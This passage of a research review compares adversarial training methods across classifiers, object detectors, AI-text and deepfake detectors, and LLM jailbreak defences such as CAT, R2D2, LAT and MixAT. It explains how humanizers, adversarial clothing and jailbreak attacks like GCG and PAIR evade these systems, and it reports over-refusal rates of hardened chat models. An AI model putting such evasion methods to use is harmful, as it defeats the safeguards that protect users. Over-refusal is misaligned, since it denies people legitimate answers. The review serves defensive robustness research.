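| Share of image covered | Faces, ordinary training | Faces, PGD noise | Faces, rectangles | Signs, ordinary training | Signs, PGD noise | Signs, rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.30% | 94.15% | 99.30% | 98.38% | 96.77% | 94.69% |
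| 5% | 80.69% | 48.26% | 98.72% | 75.87% | 86.93% | 90.68% |
| 10% | 41.21% | 34.38% | 97.83% | 58.62% | 70.21% | 88.41% |
| 20% | 9.76% | 23.54% | 81.24% | 33.10% | 51.13% | 72.30% |
| 25% | 5.75% | 19.02% | 24.19% | 22.47% | 40.77% | 58.71% |

PGD training made the face classifier much more vulnerable to small patches, though it helped against large ones. It helped the sign classifier at every patch size tested. Training on rectangles that covered about 10% of a face also protected against patches well above that size, but most of the protection was gone when patches covered 25%.

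Rectangle training did not protect the face classifier against pixel noise. With changes of up to 4 per pixel, its accuracy was between 0.4% and 3.4%, compared with 1.7% after ordinary training. The sign classifier's accuracy improved somewhat, from 25% to between 39% and 47% with changes of up to 8 per pixel.

These experiments were small and entirely digital. Wu and colleagues pasted the glasses and stickers into image files, which they argue is a harder test for the classifier than real objects, since a real attacker must also cope with printing and changing viewpoints. The 90.5% is the best result from 16 training variants on the stop signs, and the worst was 71%, still above any other method. More seriously, the glasses and stickers had fixed positions and the patches random ones, so an attacker who also optimised the position might do better.

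### Why protection against one kind of change can exclude another

Earlier in 2019, Tramèr and Boneh had proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that a model sometimes cannot resist both dense and concentrated changes. Their proof uses an artificial task with a label $y$ of +1 or −1. One strong feature, $x_0$, usually equals the label. Each of the $d$ weak features is a random number with standard deviation 1 and mean $y\eta$, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for a constant $\alpha$.

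With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 2$, $\eta$ is only 0.02, so a single weak feature is almost useless. But the sum of all 10,000 averages 200 or −200, depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

A classifier that uses only $x_0$ withstands small changes to every feature. But an attacker who may make a total change of 2 can spend it all on $x_0$ and turn +1 into −1. If the classifier adds up the weak features instead, a total change of 2 hardly matters, but shifting each feature by 0.04 moves the average sum from 200 to −200. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no other classifier avoids the problem. If $R_\infty$ is the error rate under $L_\infty$ changes of up to $2\eta$, and $R_1$ the error rate under $L_1$ changes of up to 2, then for every classifier

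$$\tfrac{1}{2}(R_\infty + R_1) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A classifier that always gives the same answer does equally well. A similar, slightly weaker theorem covers $L_\infty$ noise and small rotations or shifts of the image.

PGD training on pixel noise may have made the face classifier less robust to small patches by pushing it towards a few strong features, which a patch can then cover. Wu and colleagues did not test that explanation, and Tramèr and Boneh caution that their own task is much simpler than real data.

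In experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, a model trained on $L_\infty$ noise correctly classified 71.0% of images with such noise. Its accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose between $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ changes for each image, and to 8.7% when the attacker could choose between noise and rotations or shifts. Training on $L_1$ changes transferred better, and the resulting model still correctly classified 53.4% of images under $L_\infty$ noise.

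Training on the worse of the two attacks for each image helped a great deal. It gave 61.1% accuracy against an attacker choosing between $L_\infty$ and $L_1$, close to the maximum of 66.2% estimated from separately trained models. A model trained the same way on noise and rotations scored 65.7% when the attacker chose one or the other, but only 56.0% when the attacker combined a weaker version of each. So a model trained on several types of change may still be vulnerable to mixtures of them. The computation also grows in proportion to the number of types.

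### Attacks the defender did not foresee

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained classifiers on larger photos altered by strong elastic warping, which bends the image as if it were rubber. This training improved accuracy against strong warping but reduced it against all four other types of attack.

The group's follow-up, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), tested models on six attacks that defenders were not supposed to train on: $L_1$ changes, warping, changes to the compressed JPEG data, simulated fog, simulated snow and a textured pattern. For an attack $A$ at six sizes $\varepsilon_k$, the score is

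$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack, and ATA is the best accuracy the researchers could get by training on that attack. A score of 100 therefore means that the model does as well under the attack as the best model trained on it.

An ordinary model scored an average of 14.0 over the six attacks. Training on $L_\infty$ noise raised the average to 42.3 with a limit of 4 per pixel, but only to 31.8 with a limit of 32. Over the same range, the score against $L_\infty$ noise itself rose from 72.1 to 88.1, so a developer who tested only on that noise would have picked the model trained at 32, which did worse on the six attacks. Training on $L_2$ noise, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes, raised the average as high as 50.7. Training on both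 kinds of noise doubled the computation and gave an average of 50.9.

Kang and colleagues describe this result as little robustness to unforeseen attacks. That seems too harsh for a rise from 14.0 to 50.7, though models trained on the same attack they were tested on scored above 80. The six attacks test how far synthetic training carries over to other synthetic attacks. They aren't realistic in the sense used here, because an attacker can't, for example, arrange snowflakes in front of a camera.

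### Patches and noise together

Later work studied object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. The attacker is often a person who wants to avoid being detected. A printed patch can hide them from the model, and so can clothing with an optimised pattern, which covers much more of the body and works from more angles.

In 2025, Li, Zhu and colleagues, in *PBCAT*, trained object detectors on both kinds of change at once:

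$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + M\odot\delta_p + \delta_g, \qquad \lVert\delta_g\rVert_\infty \le 4/255.$$

Pixel values range from 0 to 1, $\delta_g$ is faint noise over the whole picture, and $\delta_p$ is a stronger change inside a patch. The mask $M$ marks which parts of the patch to keep. PBCAT places a patch at random within an object's bounding box, divides it into 64 squares, and keeps the half of the squares to which the loss is most sensitive. Each object has a 50% chance of getting a patch, so the model also trains on unpatched objects.

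The table shows how well Faster R-CNN, a common object detector, finds people. The scores are AP50, which combines the share of people the model finds with the share of its boxes that are correct. A box is correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. Of the two clothing attacks, AdvTexture uses a repeating pattern and AdvCaT resembles camouflage. All the attacks were adaptive.

| Training | Ordinary photos | Patch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
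|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| noise only (AdvOD) | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| square patches only | not given | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| square patches and noise | not given | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| full PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Li and colleagues give 63.3% instead of 60.2% for AdvTexture in their comparison of PBCAT's components, without explaining the difference.

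None of the ten tested defences that don't use adversarial training exceeded 6% against either kind of clothing. Most of them find and mask patches or filter out their effects. Noise training did much better, although the noise looks less like clothing than a patch does.

Training on patches alone did not help even against patches, which is surprising given the success of Wu and colleagues' rectangles. Part of the difference may be that Wu and colleagues searched for the most damaging position for each rectangle, while this version of PBCAT placed its squares at random. Choosing the squares by their effect on the loss also mattered a great deal in PBCAT. When Li and colleagues kept a random half of them instead, the score against AdvTexture was 14.2%.

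Doubling the width of the training patches to match the size of the clothing did not work either. The score fell from 78.3% to 63.4% against patches and from 50.8% to 24.6% against AdvTexture. Li and colleagues suspect that large, strong patches destroy too much of the object for the model to learn from, a problem that faint noise over the whole picture avoids.

The advantage of PBCAT varied between models. FCOS, another object detector, scored 53.9% against patches with ordinary training, 29.9% with noise training and 58.0% with PBCAT. PBCAT helped FCOS more against AdvTexture, raising its score from 0% to 55.1%. On a third model, DN-DETR, PBCAT reached only 16.8% against AdvTexture.

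Li and colleagues describe PBCAT as needing an amount of computation comparable to ordinary training, because it gets the gradients for the attack and for the model's weights from the same calculation. It starts from a network that has already been through adversarial training, so anyone without one has to train one first. In four videos of people wearing adversarial clothes, the model trained with PBCAT found the wearer in most frames. The videos came from the researchers who created the two clothing attacks, so the test didn't include new clothes designed to defeat PBCAT.

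### What other recent work adds

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared 11 defences under 13 patch attacks. Training existing defences on more varied patches raised their AP50 by 15.09%, but adaptive attacks could still substantially bypass them. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) recommends training on patches placed where someone could really put them, because a patch on a vehicle and one beside it affect the model differently. It tested attacks on one object detector and did not try the recommended training.

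The contrast between dense and concentrated changes also appears in malware detection. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, training on altered files did not protect against PGD, and PGD training did not consistently help against altered files, even with a perturbation limit four times as large. According to the paper, this is because PGD changes the whole input slightly, while the file attack makes a few structured changes.

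*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found a similar boundary in text. A spam detector trained on a few kinds of edit was tested on others from the same family, such as changes to spacing. It scored within 2.3 points of a detector trained on all of them, and sometimes slightly higher. The training protected it much less, and less evenly, against edits that work differently, such as changes to character encoding.

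Nobody seems to have found a general remedy. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews attempts to improve robustness by training on several attacks, changing the training objective, enlarging the model or combining several models, and describes the gains from each as limited. Larger models and combinations of models also need too much computation for practical use.

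## Detectors of machine-written text and machine-made images

Someone hiding that a machine made a text or picture can change every word or pixel, as long as the result stays good enough for its purpose, whereas malware must still run after an attacker alters it. People put essays through rewriting tools, and they crop, compress and re-upload pictures. Developers often train detectors on much smaller changes, such as misspellings and pixel noise.

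### What the detectors look for and how people evade them

Some text detectors measure how predictable a text is, because language models tend to generate words to which other language models also assign a high probability. Others are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing. Paraphrasing can cause both kinds to misclassify text, since it replaces much of the wording they rely on.

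*DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) examined 19 online paraphrasers and "humanizers", which rewrite machine-written text to get it past detectors. All three authors work for Pangram Labs, which sells a detector. With each detector set to flag 5% of human texts, the commercial detector GPTZero caught 99.73% of machine-written academic texts, but only 60.04% once a humanizer had rewritten them. The detection rate of Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is, fell from 94.15% to 28.23%.

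Humanizers usually make the writing worse. Some of the poorer ones added invented citations or nonsensical sentences. When Masrour and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the more fluent of the original and rewritten texts, it chose the rewritten one 26.0% of the time for the best tools and 2.67% for the worst. So even attacks that people really use don't always preserve the text quality an attacker wants.

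Many image detectors look for traces that a generator leaves in fine texture or in the picture's frequencies, which describe how brightness varies from pixel to pixel. Others consist of a simple classifier on top of a general-purpose image model. Social media platforms shrink and compress uploads, which can erase fine traces even when nobody is trying to evade detection.

### An attacker and a detector that learn together

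In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a text detector, GREATER-D, against an automated attacker, GREATER-A. The attacker replaces a few influential words in a machine-written text with others of the same part of speech. It has access only to the detector's output, so it uses a second, openly available model to estimate which words are influential.

Let $X$ be a machine-written text, $\tilde X$ the altered version and $c$ the correct label. If $P$ is the probability that the detector gives to a label, the detector minimises

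$$L_D = -\log P(c\mid X) - \log P(c\mid \tilde X),$$

which penalises it for misjudging either version. The attacker minimises

$$L_A = \lambda L_{\text{adv}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{imp}}.$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the detector classifies the altered text as human-written, and $L_{\text{imp}}$ measures the error in the attacker's estimates of how much each word matters. Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.05, which puts most of the weight on estimating word importance. In each training step, the attacker updates first, and then the detector trains on the attacker's new texts.

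The researchers tested the detector on ten kinds of altered text and six attacks that search for its weaknesses. It had trained on only one of these, GREATER-A. They also trained the same small language model, XLM-RoBERTa, in other ways, including the method of *RADAR* (2023), an early attempt to train a detector and a paraphraser against each other. The table shows attack success rates in percent. The character edits include look-alike letters and switched capitals, and "embedding noise" means small shifts in the numbers that represent each word.

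| Attack | No hardening | Character edits | Paraphrases | Random deletion | Embedding noise | RADAR | GREATER-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 34.65 | 4.58 | 32.33 | 16.74 | 33.19 | 18.76 | 8.85 |
| Paraphrasing | 70.58 | 54.65 | 6.27 | 32.10 | 67.98 | 2.08 | 3.45 |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 72.29 | 70.76 | 70.02 | 11.07 | 69.25 | 14.46 | 6.11 |
| GREATER-A | 96.58 | 87.08 | 84.34 | 62.17 | 89.26 | 71.04 | 46.08 |
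| Average of all tests | 45.20 | 37.52 | 35.93 | 15.67 | 42.93 | 18.55 | 5.53 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues had tested whether training on misspellings protects against synonyms, but not the reverse. The comparison here tests both directions, with paraphrases in place of synonyms. Training on either character edits or paraphrases protected well against the same kind of attack but poorly against the other. Neither helped much against TextFooler.

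Training with embedding noise barely helped against any attack in the table, and a variant that fits the noise to each word raised TextFooler's success rate from 72.29% to 94.02%. But training with random deletion, which is just as artificial and isn't aimed at the detector's weaknesses, gave a much lower average attack success rate than training on real paraphrases, so in these results more realistic training did not consistently make detectors more robust.

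Whether the training attack adapts to the detector seems to matter more. RADAR and the "paraphrases" detector both trained on paraphrased text, but only RADAR's paraphraser learned from the detector. TextFooler succeeded 14.46% of the time against RADAR and 70.02% against the other detector. When Li and colleagues trained GREATER-D for six passes on a fixed set of attacked texts, paraphrasing still succeeded 34.08% of the time, compared with 3.45% when the attacker kept learning.

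GREATER-A's attacks may not be realistic. Anyone could submit its output, but few people trying to pass off a machine-written article as human-written would accept the errors it introduces. In the paper's examples, it changes the Battle of Amiens to the "Exam of Amiens" and "Scottish" to "Grave". Training on these texts still protected against paraphrasing almost as well as RADAR did, so the training examples did not need to preserve the meaning of the original text.

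The protection varied a lot between models. Across seven other language models trained the same way, paraphrasing succeeded between 1.73% and 43.40% of the time. GREATER-A still succeeded 46.08% of the time against the detector trained on it.

### Low success rates and false alarms

The detector trained on fixed paraphrases improved greatly against paraphrases but little against other attacks. Random deletion, RADAR and GREATER-D lowered the success rate of every attack in the table, but this would also happen if the detectors flagged more texts of every kind, and Li and colleagues give no false positive rate to rule that out. Their attacker also edits only machine-written texts, which could teach the detector to treat any odd word as a sign of machine writing.

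Their tests in German are some reassurance. GREATER-D had an accuracy of 72.86% and an $F_1$ score of 77.76%, which combines the share of machine-written texts that the detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. If $e$ is the share of all texts it gets wrong and $t$ the share that are machine-written and correctly flagged, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{2t+e}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{F_1\,e}{2(1-F_1)} \approx 47.4\%.$$

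The rest of GREATER-D's correct answers, about 25.4% of the test set, must be human texts that it labelled as human. The same calculation gives 19.8% for the undefended detector, so the training seems to have lowered the false positive rate on German texts. The rate was still far too high. If half the test texts were human-written, GREATER-D flagged about half of those as machine-written.

RADAR did worse in a test by Masrour and colleagues on student essays, many of them by people writing in a second language. At its default threshold, it flagged 51.87% of the human essays and 70.67% of the machine-written ones. When the researchers set the threshold to flag 5% of human essays, it caught 3.33% of the machine-written ones, fewer than random flagging would. It doesn't fail on all writing, since it caught 62.4% of paraphrased texts from a more varied benchmark at the same false positive rate.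 Li and colleagues had retrained the method on their own model and data, so the two studies tested different detectors.

### Training on the output of humanizers

Masrour and colleagues built their own detector from a language model with 12 billion parameters. They trained one version without humanizer output and others with a small amount of it. In the main version, this output made up 0.68% of the training data, and they repeated it 18 times to give it more weight. They ran both human and machine-written texts through humanizers and kept the original labels, so that the detector could not treat signs of a humanizer as proof of machine authorship.

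| Humanizer output in training | Humanized texts caught at 5% false positives | Humanized texts caught at default threshold | False positives at default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95.74% | 73.07% | 0.27% |
| best tools | 98.26% | 97.47% | 3.4% |
| best tools, machine-written texts only | 96.83% | 95.60% | 3.2% |
| all tools | 98.92% | 98.93% | 6.0% |

Much of the large apparent gain from the added training at the default threshold comes from the detector flagging more texts of every kind. A university that checked 10,000 human essays would wrongly flag about 27 without the added training and 340 with it. At equal false positive rates, the added training still improves detection by 2.5 points, reducing the share of humanized texts missed from 4.3% to 1.7%.

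Rewriting human texts as well added about 1.4 points at a false positive rate of 5%. Masrour and colleagues left the poorer tools out of their final version because including them raised false positives at the default threshold. But at equal false positive rates, the version trained on all the tools did at least as well as the final one.

They describe the detector as robust to humanizers it had not seen in training, but don't give separate results for those humanizers. The version trained without humanizer output is better evidence, because every humanizer was new to it and it still caught 95.74% at the 5% setting. Its ordinary training data, which came from many language models and many kinds of writing, apparently accounted for most of this robustness. The machine-written test essays came from the same set of language models as the training texts, so the experiment didn't test the detector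 on newer models.

Masrour and colleagues also built a humanizer to evade their own detector by fine-tuning GPT-4o on rewritten texts that had evaded it. The detector caught 93.2% of the humanizer's output at its default threshold and all of it at the 5% setting. They made only one such attempt and did not test it against the version trained without humanizer output, so it is unclear whether the added training helped. They also did not train a version on misspellings or other synthetic changes, so the study compares training on realistic attacks only with no adversarial training.

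Rewriting can even make a machine-written text easier to detect. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to rewrite ChatGPT texts in one or two rounds. Detectors identified the texts more easily after the first, light rewrite, apparently because the second model had added patterns of its own. The heavier rewrite moved scores towards the threshold but didn't make the texts look clearly human. Masrour and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their custom humanizer mostly failed. The 2026 test used a weak rewriter and no hardened detectors, so it doesn't show what a good commercial tool can do.

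### Deepfake detectors and unfamiliar fakes

*DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) tests adversarial training when an attacker has to prepare an attack on a different model from the defender's. The study varied the models' architecture, the source of their training data and the balance between classes. The tasks were simple, such as telling cats from dogs, but the study is large, with about 130,000 tests of nine kinds of adversarial training.

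Adversarial training made the model more vulnerable in 20.53% of the assessments. Nearly three-quarters of these failures involved attacks that had succeeded less than 20% of the time before training, where a few extra successes look like a large relative increase. Since every source model attacked every target, the paper's figures also imply that training increased vulnerability in about 25% of assessments when the attacker's and defender's architectures differed, and in about 12% when they matched. Whether their data sources differed hardly mattered, with rates of about 20% in one case and 21% in the other.

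The nine methods included training on everyday image changes, such as blur, random noise and black boxes. Training on these changes gave smaller but steadier gains than training on gradient-based attacks. It helped a little against weak attacks and did poorly against strong ones. Training on gradient-based attacks that grew stronger and adapted to the model worked best against strong attacks, but its failures were also the most severe.

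In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (January 2026) applied the framework to five detectors of faked faces. They trained the detectors on FaceForensics++, which contains four forgery methods, and tested them on it and on Celeb-DF-V2, which uses a different face-swapping method. One-fifth of each hardened detector's training images contained pixel noise from one or more of three attacks: PGD, the single-step FGSM, and FPBA, which also alters the image's frequencies. Some versions used attacks generated using all five detector architectures instead of only the detector's own. The table shows the share of attacked images that the detectors misclassified.

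| Training attacks | Familiar dataset, same architecture | Familiar dataset, other architecture | New dataset, same architecture | New dataset, other architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53% | 55.8% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, several architectures | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| all three | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| all three, several architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |
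| FPBA, several architectures | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |

More varied training clearly helped on the familiar dataset. Training on several attacks helped most when the attacker used the same architecture as the detector, and training on examples from several architectures helped most when the attacker used a different one. On the new dataset, almost all the gains vanished, and most versions did slightly worse than the undefended detectors. The exception was training on FPBA examples from several architectures, which improved results by a few points.

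Serrano and colleagues also trained on two attacks and tested on the third. On the familiar dataset, training on PGD and FGSM lowered FPBA's success rate against the same architecture from 85.8% to 35.7%. On the new dataset, the rate rose from 45.5% to 64.1%.

Adversarial training had little effect on how well detectors classified unattacked images. Training on all three attacks from several architectures lowered AUC from 95.4% to 94.3% on the familiar dataset and raised it from 79.8% to 82.9% on the new one. The paper doesn't report false positive rates.

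In the new-dataset tests, all the models had trained on FaceForensics++, and only the images under attack came from Celeb-DF-V2. The results therefore show whether protection extends to an unfamiliar kind of fake, although Serrano and colleagues present them as cases in which attacker and defender have different data. The results are also harder to interpret because they count every misclassified image, including those the detector would have got wrong without an attack. The detector's AUC was about 80%, so there were probably many of these.

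The familiar-dataset results, however, probably overstate robustness. All the attack images were made using undefended detectors, so no attack was optimised against a hardened one. The 1.1% figure shows that a detector can learn to resist noise made for its undefended version. Every attack was also pixel noise, with no compression or resizing. The study therefore compares training on synthetic perturbations with no adversarial training, and doesn't test the changes that most uploaded pictures undergo.

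### Re-uploaded pictures and a commercial detector

Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) did include compression in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, since revised to cover images made by GPT-4o. They tested four detectors trained on images from the generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. To simulate a typical social media upload, they shrank each picture to 75% of its size and compressed it. For a severe case, they added blur, noise and heavier compression. Without an attack, and with the detectors set to flag 5% of real photos, the share of fakes caught fell from 59.7% to 48.5% after typical processing and to 34.8% after severe processing.

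The most effective attack optimised pixel noise against three detectors at once, while randomly resizing the image, and was then tested on the fourth. It reduced the average AUC from 87.5% to almost zero. Typical image processing barely weakened the attack. The paper's tables give different AUCs after processing, 1.5% in one and an average of about 9% in another, but both are much worse than guessing.

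An AUC near zero means the detectors rated almost every real photo as more likely to be fake than the fakes. This was possible because Mavali and colleagues also altered the real photos to make them look generated. Someone who only wants to pass off a fake cannot alter everybody else's photos, so these figures overstate the damage such an attacker could do.

They then attacked HIVE, a commercial detector, without access to its workings. On 200 images, its AUC fell from 98.9% to 76.6%. With its threshold set to flag 5% of real photos, the share of fakes it caught fell from 99% to 30%. The test was small because HIVE's website limits use, but the company confirmed the result. More noise did not always hide more fakes. On one of the two sets of images, doubling the noise limit raised the share of fakes that HIVE caught at its recommended threshold from 72% to 82%, though HIVE also flagged more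 of the altered real photos.

To defend one detector, UnivFD, Mavali and colleagues replaced its image model with RobustCLIP, a version of the same model that other researchers had fine-tuned on adversarial pixel noise. They retrained only the simple classifier on top. The table shows the share of fakes the detector caught at a 5% false positive rate when the fine-tuning noise was limited to 2 or 4 per pixel.

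| Images | Original detector | RobustCLIP, limit 2 | RobustCLIP, limit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered | 65.9% | 62.4% | 54.4% |
| typical processing | 60.9% | 53.9% | 51.1% |
| severe processing | 66.4% | 48.1% | 45.3% |
| attacked | 0.0% | 16.9% | 29.7% |
| attacked, typical processing | 0.0% | 38.7% | 35.9% |
| attacked, severe processing | 6.1% | 30.3% | 25.5% |

Adversarial training on synthetic perturbations protected against synthetic attacks, even after the images were compressed. It did not help with images that had been processed but not attacked. The original detector caught about as many fakes after severe processing as before, while the detection rates of the two RobustCLIP versions fell by 14 and 9 points. A developer whose users mostly repost compressed images would catch fewer fakes after switching to RobustCLIP.

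The test images came from several generators absent from the detector's training data, but Mavali and colleagues report only averages for the hardened versions, so a gain on one generator could hide a failure on another. They also reused the attacks from their earlier tests. One of these attacks queries the target detector directly, and both RobustCLIP versions caught about 38% of the fakes altered this way. The paper doesn't describe rebuilding the other attacks for the new image model, and an attacker who rebuilt them would probably get more fakes through.

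## Language models trained on embedding perturbations and attacked with jailbreak prompts

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a fixed vector for each one, called its embedding. Users can type any sequence of tokens, but no text can produce the slightly shifted embeddings that researchers train models on to stop jailbreaks. Pixel noise is also artificial, but an attacker can save a noisy picture and upload it. Language models are therefore a harder test of synthetic perturbations than malware or images, because the jailbreaks have to be typed and the training inputs can't be.

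In earlier tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, training on embedding noise barely helped a detector of machine-written text, so there is little reason for optimism that similar training will protect language models from jailbreak prompts.

### Refusal as a kind of detection

A chat model that refuses harmful requests makes much the same decision as a detector. A refusal corresponds to a flag, a jailbreak to an evasion attack, and the refusal of a harmless request to a false positive. Researchers call this last error over-refusal and often measure it with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests, such as how to kill a computer process, that resemble harmful ones.

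However, a detector has a threshold, so researchers can set two detectors to the same false positive rate before comparing them. A chat model's refusals have no such setting. If a hardened model resists more jailbreaks and also answers fewer harmless questions, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from recognising attacks. (Separate classifiers that screen prompts are detectors in the ordinary sense and do have thresholds.)

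A chat model also produces text instead of a label. It can begin to comply and then stop, so researchers usually need another model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Its answers can also vary between attempts. In tests for *MixAT* (2025), which compares several kinds of adversarial training, researchers gave one hardened model each harmful prompt ten times. Making its answers more random hardly changed the attacks' average success rate, but it raised the chance of at least one harmful answer in the ten attempts.

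Synthetic training suits language models better than malware detectors in one respect, because the label stays correct after the perturbation. If a perturbation stops malware from working, the label "malware" becomes wrong, and a detector trained on the result learns something false. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a chat model should never produce harmful content, whichever prompt triggers it. If shifted embeddings push a model towards a harmful answer, "refuse" is therefore the correct label even though nobody can say what the shifted prompt means.

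### Continuous adversarial training

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) called their method continuous adversarial training (CAT) because embeddings, unlike tokens, can vary continuously. Each harmful request $x$ in the training data comes with a harmful answer $\hat y$ and a safe answer $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that."

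CAT first searches for a change $\delta$ to the request's embeddings that makes the harmful answer more likely. It takes ten steps of the form

$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^t)\big), \qquad \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ generates $\hat y$ given the shifted request, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The change $\delta_i$ to each token's embedding has length at most $\varepsilon$, which Xhonneux and colleagues set to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's length. That is probably far too little to turn one token into another, so CAT is not just a fast way to train on word substitutions.

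The training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss

$$L = -\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta) + \log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta) - \log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u).$$

The first term is low when the model refuses despite the noise, and the second is low when the model is unlikely to give the harmful answer. The third term uses ordinary requests $x_u$ and their answers $y_u$. Without this term, the model could get a low loss by refusing everything.

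A second version, CAPO, does not need ordinary conversations in its training data. It compares the model's probabilities with those of the original model and aims for a fixed margin between the refusal and the harmful answer. Once the model reaches that margin, training stops widening it.

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 40 harmful requests that were not in the training data. They used three attacks that produce ordinary text. GCG searches for a string of tokens to add to the request, AutoDAN evolves whole jailbreak prompts, and PAIR has another language model repeatedly rewrite the request. CAT made every model considerably more robust on average, although PAIR still often succeeded against two of them. Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO resisted every attack.

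To check whether the noise had caused the gain in robustness, the researchers fine-tuned another model, Gemma, with the CAPO method but without the noise. Gemma became no more robust. This result is the study's best evidence that perturbations with no equivalent in text can protect against typed attacks.

They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that developers could use the first to estimate the second. But their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation that high would have with only four models. The correlation also covers only GCG, so it does not show that embedding attacks can predict how a model will do against rewritten requests.

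### Training on token strings instead

Earlier in 2024, Mazeika and colleagues had introduced a realistic alternative, R2D2, along with the HarmBench test set. R2D2 trains a model to refuse requests that contain suffixes generated by GCG. These suffixes look like nonsense, but anyone can paste them into a chat window.

Searching through tokens takes far more computation than following a gradient through embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,567.8 seconds for one batch of R2D2 training and 3.2 seconds for one batch of CAT training. R2D2's batches are four times as large, so it takes about 120 times as long per example.

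The saving over a whole training run may be smaller. At 1,567.8 seconds per batch, R2D2's 2,000 steps would take about 871 hours on one processor, but its developers reported 128 processor-hours (16 hours on eight processors). R2D2 stores its suffixes and refines them only every few steps, which may explain part of the gap. *MixAT* puts the cost of training a 7-billion-parameter model at $192 for R2D2 and $20 for CAT.

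It is unclear whether R2D2 or CAT gives better protection. On the same base model, Zephyr-7B, Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. *MixAT* reports the opposite pattern, with 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against the CAT model that Xhonneux and colleagues had released. Both teams used 40 requests from HarmBench, and neither paper accounts for the other's result. PAIR's success depends on which model rewrites the prompts and how many attempts it gets, so a single PAIR figure is weak evidence.

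R2D2 clearly did worse on harmless requests, answering only 30% of 40 simple ones worded like the harmful requests in HarmBench, while the released CAT model answered 97.5%. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that R2D2 tended to refuse commands phrased like its training data and to answer polite questions, whether or not they were harmful. It had learned the style of the dataset, much as the PDF detectors may have learned patterns typical of EvadeML. Xhonneux and colleagues also saw some of the same behaviour in informal conversations with their own models.

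### Perturbing the model's internal activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) shifts a language model's activations instead of its embeddings. Activations are the vectors that each layer produces as the model processes the embeddings. Like CAT, LAT uses gradients to find the shift. A later version by Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) targets particular harmful answers.

The results vary widely. For *MixAT*, researchers retrained Zephyr-7B with two versions of LAT. With the first, at least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of harmful requests. The second lowered this to 52.5%, but the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, which is worse than guessing. For a released LAT version of Llama-3-8B, at least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests, but the figure was 67.5% when the researchers trained their own copy with the public code.

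### Adding paraphrases to the noise

The MixAT method combines embedding noise with realistic attacks. For half of the training batches, it rewrites the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies and then adds noise to the embeddings of the rewritten text:

$$\hat x = R(x)+\delta, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon.$$

$R(x)$ is a paraphrase that anyone could type. The other half of the batches add noise to the original request, as CAT does. The paraphrases move training to a different region of embedding space, and the noise covers the area around each paraphrase.

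The table shows attack success rates for Zephyr-7B in percent. "Any attack" is the share of the 40 requests that succeeded either unmodified or under at least one of six attacks. The last column is the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered.

| Training | Paraphrasing | PAIR | GCG | Human-written jailbreaks | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
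| none | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 65.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
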